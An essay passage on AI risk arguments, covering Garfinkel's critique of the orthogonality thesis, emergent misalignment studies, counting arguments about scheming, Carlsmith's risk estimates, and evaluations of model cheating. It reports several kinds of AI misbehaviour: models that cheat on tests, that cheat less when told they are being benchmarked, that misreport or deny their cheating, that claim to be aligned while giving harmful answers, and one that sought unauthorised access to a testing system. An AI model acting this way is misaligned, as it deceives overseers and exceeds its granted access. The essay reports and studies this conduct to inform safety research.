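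His reply depends on weak systems showing the same faults as strong ones. But a system may learn an unintended goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and different behaviour only in a new setting. A commenter in the forum discussion gave the usual example, that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but humans now pursue other things. This is awkward for Garfinkel because evolution is one of his own cases of goals and capabilities developing together, yet the resulting goals did not match what evolution selected for. He acknowledges that arguments about mesa-optimisation, in which a learned system runs its own internal search for ways to achieve something, may count against his optimism. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, though, he suggests that such systems are more ordinary than people tend to assume if goals are understood broadly.

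All this assumes that the builders want a safe system. Garfinkel considers two cases where they don't, and thinks both are unlikely. A state might build something like a paperclip-maker as a doomsday weapon to deter its enemies, but it would struggle to convince anyone that the weapon worked, and using it might destroy the state too. A group that wanted to destroy humanity might also build one once the technology had spread, but few people want that, and those who do would probably lack the computing power and skilled engineers at first. These are reasonable guesses about politics, but his account of how goals form gives no reason to think a deliberately harmful system would be hard to build.

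Soren Elverlin answered the interview with two video presentations in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI*. In a short written summary, which he calls incomplete, he says several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises don't appear in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The slot may be one example, because in the older stories an AI often improves itself to help it achieve something, so it must already have a goal before it becomes superintelligent. If Elverlin is right, Garfinkel has been unfair to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But other people did make the inference Garfinkel rejects, including Robert Miles in his version of the counting argument, and the inference is poor even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky didn't make it.

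### Emergent misalignment

Garfinkel made most of these arguments before chatbots became common. Developers now build language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers use more examples and feedback to turn it into an assistant. Researchers can then fine-tune the finished model, training it a little more on a narrow set of examples, to see whether its behavior and abilities change together.

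Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by giving malicious advice or arguing that AI should enslave humans. This emergent misalignment did not appear when the researchers added an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as teaching people about security.

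The team published the work in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to a Japanese-language summary from Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers found the effect in other models, including one of Alibaba's Qwen models. How the bad behaviour spreads between tasks is still unclear, according to Nature Asia's English release (2026).

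*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) later tested whether fine-tuning on insecure code reduced the models' abilities. It gave four families of models 228 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and asked each question ten times. No family showed a statistically detectable loss. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, but the margins of error included zero, and Qwen3.5 did slightly better than before. A test this small could miss a modest loss, and MMLU measures knowledge more than the ability to carry out long plans.

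The result also depends on the training data. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no change in MMLU scores after fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a malicious character, but a consistent decline after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. A model that gives dangerous medical advice may simply have learned false medicine. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests can confuse misalignment with lost capability. Its benchmark tracks both, along with eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

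On Garfinkel's behavioural definition, then, goals and capabilities can vary separately to a considerable degree. A small amount of training changed what it was useful to say a model was trying to do, but left most of its measured knowledge in place. When the training examples included an innocent reason for writing insecure code, the model still learned to write it but didn't become broadly malicious. These results look a lot like Deep Blue's minus sign, but a model that gives various kinds of misaligned answers about a fifth of the time isn't necessarily pursuing any one aim, and these experiments don't show that it has a stable final goal.

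But the experiments don't support the picture of a slot for goals either. Training the models on one narrow kind of behaviour also produced many others. Earlier training seems to affect the outcome too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning, including in models that had only been through pretraining. They could use this activity to predict, to some extent, how aligned the answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning.

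Training in stages weakens one part of Garfinkel's argument. In 2020 a commenter told him that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, seemed to have separate capabilities and goals. Garfinkel replied that if GPT-3 had a goal, it was to produce text that would be unsurprising on the internet, and that training had given it both this goal and the skill to achieve it. He said developers would have to change both to get a great novelist out of it. This is a fair description of pretraining, and it also fits the reinforcement learning that developers now use to make models better at mathematics and programming. But pretraining gives a model a lot of knowledge that it can use for many purposes, and later training can redirect that knowledge with relatively little training. A language model can therefore acquire a bad disposition when it is already very capable, whereas the dust robot revealed its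 bad goal while it was still incompetent.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* draws a more hopeful conclusion from pretraining. It argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge from their training text, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. Models probably learn a lot about what people value. But people also write about cruelty and deceit, and the fine-tuned models could draw on that too. Emergent misalignment shows that a model can behave much worse while keeping nearly everything it has learned.

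It also gives some support to Garfinkel's hope that people will notice problems early, since researchers found these faults by asking ordinary questions, and many of the answers were blatantly bad. Other cases may be harder to spot. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but said they were aligned, so a developer who relied on asking the models whether they were aligned would have missed the problem.

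## Which goals are likely: replies and evidence

In the forum discussion of Garfinkel's interview, one reader tried to defend the older arguments by giving the orthogonality thesis a smaller role. The reader wrote that any case for AI risk needs the thesis, but must also show that the thesis applies to the way people will actually develop AI and that the resulting systems will have the sort of goals that lead to instrumental convergence. On this view, the early writers' only mistake was to treat a rough picture as the whole argument, and later work filled in the details, as happens in a young science.

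Garfinkel accepted the thesis itself, so the two largely agreed. The worry about misaligned AI depends on the thesis, because if every highly intelligent machine had to be benevolent, none would be misaligned. But we can be certain of a necessary premise and still know very little about how likely the conclusion is. A house fire needs oxygen, for example, but knowing that a house contains oxygen doesn't help an insurer estimate its risk of fire. Garfinkel did have some sympathy for a looser worry, that AI systems more powerful than us might have goals that differ from ours in subtle but important ways, and that developers might find this hard to prevent. He wasn't sure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument.

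### Counting goals

The counting argument, which Robert Miles used to put the burden of proof on optimists, is one way to supply the missing probability. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a version that concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to gain power. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few specific ones would make it behave well without pretending, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

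Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Their example is a network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions, and the number of ways to answer them all while agreeing with the 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways give wrong answers to nearly every new question. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but networks do learn to answer them.

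Tom Goldstein and colleagues made networks that fail in this way by rewarding image-sorting networks for doing badly on questions outside the training set. These networks scored almost perfectly in training and about as well as a coin toss on new questions. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but was very unlikely to produce one. It found a network that scored 98.5%.

According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to assign equal probability to each option without justification. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, illustrates the problem with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line drawn across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle.

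- If you choose the line's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2.
- If you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over something different. A "random goal" is just as undefined until someone says how the goal is drawn.

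A commenter on the post replied that this uncertainty doesn't help optimists much, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any method that doesn't deliberately favour them. The post's author responded that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers train AI. That seems right, and Garfinkel's aeroplane windows illustrate the same point.

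The best answer to Belrose and Pope is to count programs instead of behaviours, an idea that commenters on their essay credit to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Suppose a program has N bits and a rule takes up k of them. The remaining N − k bits can have any values, so 2^(N−k) programs follow the rule, a fraction 2^(−k) of the total. A rule that is 20 bits shorter therefore has about a million times as many programs. Addition is a much shorter rule than a list of arbitrary answers, so counting programs correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous, and that only research on real networks can show which kind of simplicity training favours.

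It is less clear what we can predict about goals from this count. One commenter described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though countless bizarre goals would still have fitted the data. Another commenter answered that this remedy could fail on a system capable of scheming. Such a system might give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, because doing so would help it later, and then the training data couldn't rule out any goal. This commenter accepted that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

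So the argument depends on whether training produces schemers, which we can't settle by counting goals. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That is much too confident, because although they give good reasons to reject one argument for scheming, they only briefly sketch their reasons for thinking that training would avoid it.

### What training teaches

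Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that might be aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all black dots are flies, natural selection doesn't favor one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope think the difference doesn't matter, because the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. But it would matter if someone moved the frog to a room with black dots painted on the walls, and developers do something similar when they give an AI system a new job or more power.

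Two kinds of training failure bear on which goals are likely. In reward misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. In goal misgeneralization, the reward may be correct, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in training. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

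These cases are better evidence than a count of possible goals, because real training produced goals that nobody wanted. But we can't use them to estimate how often that happens, because people collect striking failures without counting the total number of training runs.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that the problem is general, because training rewards what a system does and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In an example from the book's online supplement, an AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and these motives could lead to very different behaviour once it was much more intelligent. They cite human evolution as a precedent, as a commenter did in reply to Garfinkel. They conclude that powerful AIs built with anything like present methods would have alien preferences and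 would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, argues that the book relies on this analogy instead of evidence and offers no theory that data could refute. The analogy is also imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and deliberately train a system on the situations that worry them. The barn example shows that good behaviour in training leaves the motive uncertain, but Yudkowsky and Soares still need a reason to think that training favours strange motives over the intended one. Many wrong ways of doing addition also fit the training data, yet networks don't learn them. The coin and key agents provide a reason to expect strange motives in simple systems in repetitive environments, where the wrong goal was easy to learn and nothing in training penalised it. It is less clear how far this applies to systems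 that learn from a huge variety of tasks.

### Putting numbers on the argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Garfinkel reviewed the report and gave his own figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 30% |
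| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 15% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion worth | 65% | 50% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% |
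| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.4% |

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The figures are several years old and are personal judgements about loosely defined claims. Carlsmith calls his own estimate "highly-unstable". Someone who is now certain of the first premise but keeps the other probabilities unchanged would get about 8% from Carlsmith's figures and a little over 1% from Garfinkel's.

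The orthogonality thesis is part of the background to the third of the six premises, which concerns the difficulty of alignment, and has no probability of its own. If intelligence guaranteed good goals, safe systems would be easy to build and the probability of the third premise would be close to zero. The thesis removes that reason for a figure near zero, but gives no reason to choose 40% over 15%. Garfinkel accepts the thesis and still chose 15%, partly because he thinks selecting for systems that don't seek power may be easy in practice. The gap between 40% and 15% is the biggest proportional difference between the two columns. If he had chosen 40% and changed nothing else, his total would have been about 1.1%.

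Other reviewers disagreed even more about the third premise. Thorstad gave it 0.1%, while the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 75%. Kokotajlo and Soares also worried that splitting a disaster into many steps can make it look unlikely. If six steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all six happening is only 26%. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Either way of dividing the problem can skew the estimate, so the total is only as reliable as the reasons behind each figure.

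### From some misalignment to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment would be unsurprising. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophe requires an agent that cares far too little about humans losing power, or that wants something else enough to outweigh that concern. Thorstad argues that the known cases of misspecification and misgeneralization show nothing close to this degree of misalignment.

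He also distinguishes what would help an agent achieve its goals from what the agent would do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful and still refuse to take it from humanity.

The green tea example doesn't count against Carlsmith's third premise, because that premise is only about systems that would seek power in unintended ways. But that means his 40% estimate already includes a judgement about power-seeking, and Thorstad objects that the arguments for that judgement are too weak.

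Thorstad's evidence for optimism is weak too. He expects misgeneralization to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. GPT-4o clearly understood what was wrong with the plan, which the key-collecting agent could not have done. But understanding morality is different from caring about it, as Dung argued about superintelligence. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also a poor test of what an agent would do.

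In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. He represents those goals by a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and draws the function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. He assumes that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value. He finds some truth in the claim that such agents would tend to seek power, but proves a limit on it. We often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. A fortune and a seat in parliament, for instance, are useful for different things. The prediction is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

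Tarsney uses a random draw to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, much like the uniform pick from 1,000 goals in the earlier example. Developers don't choose goals at random, so he adds two premises to connect the result to real systems. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that intelligence won't guarantee an aversion to power. The second is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before deploying an agent, that they have removed any tendency to seek power. He says it is unclear whether the second premise will turn out to be true.

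### What tests have measured

Tests provide some evidence about how current AI systems behave, though not about how a superintelligence would. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating during its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that wasn't the target. More capable models didn't cheat noticeably more or less often. AISI thinks the details of training have a large effect.

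This bears on the independence reading, at least for one kind of behaviour in one group of models. If cheating rates don't vary with capability, knowing how capable a model is won't help much in predicting whether it cheats. But AISI used another AI model to detect cheating, which may have missed some attempts. If stronger models hide their cheating better, a real increase could look like no trend.

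The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, so the developer's name alone isn't a good guide. The estimates are imprecise (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is at 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the extremes is far too large to be noise. Anyone predicting whether an agent will cheat would learn much more from knowing which model it is than from the orthogonality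 thesis.

Neither set of tests measures final goals. A model that cheats might care about its score, or about pleasing the user, or might have no stable goal at all. A low score is also ambiguous, because a system with a harmful final goal could behave well while it thought someone was watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence that models respond to being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

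Cheating also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A developer who tested agents only one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a group.

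Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, they didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. This is another reason to be wary of Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Its only goal may have been to finish the task, but it sought access that nobody had given it, a small-scale example of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.
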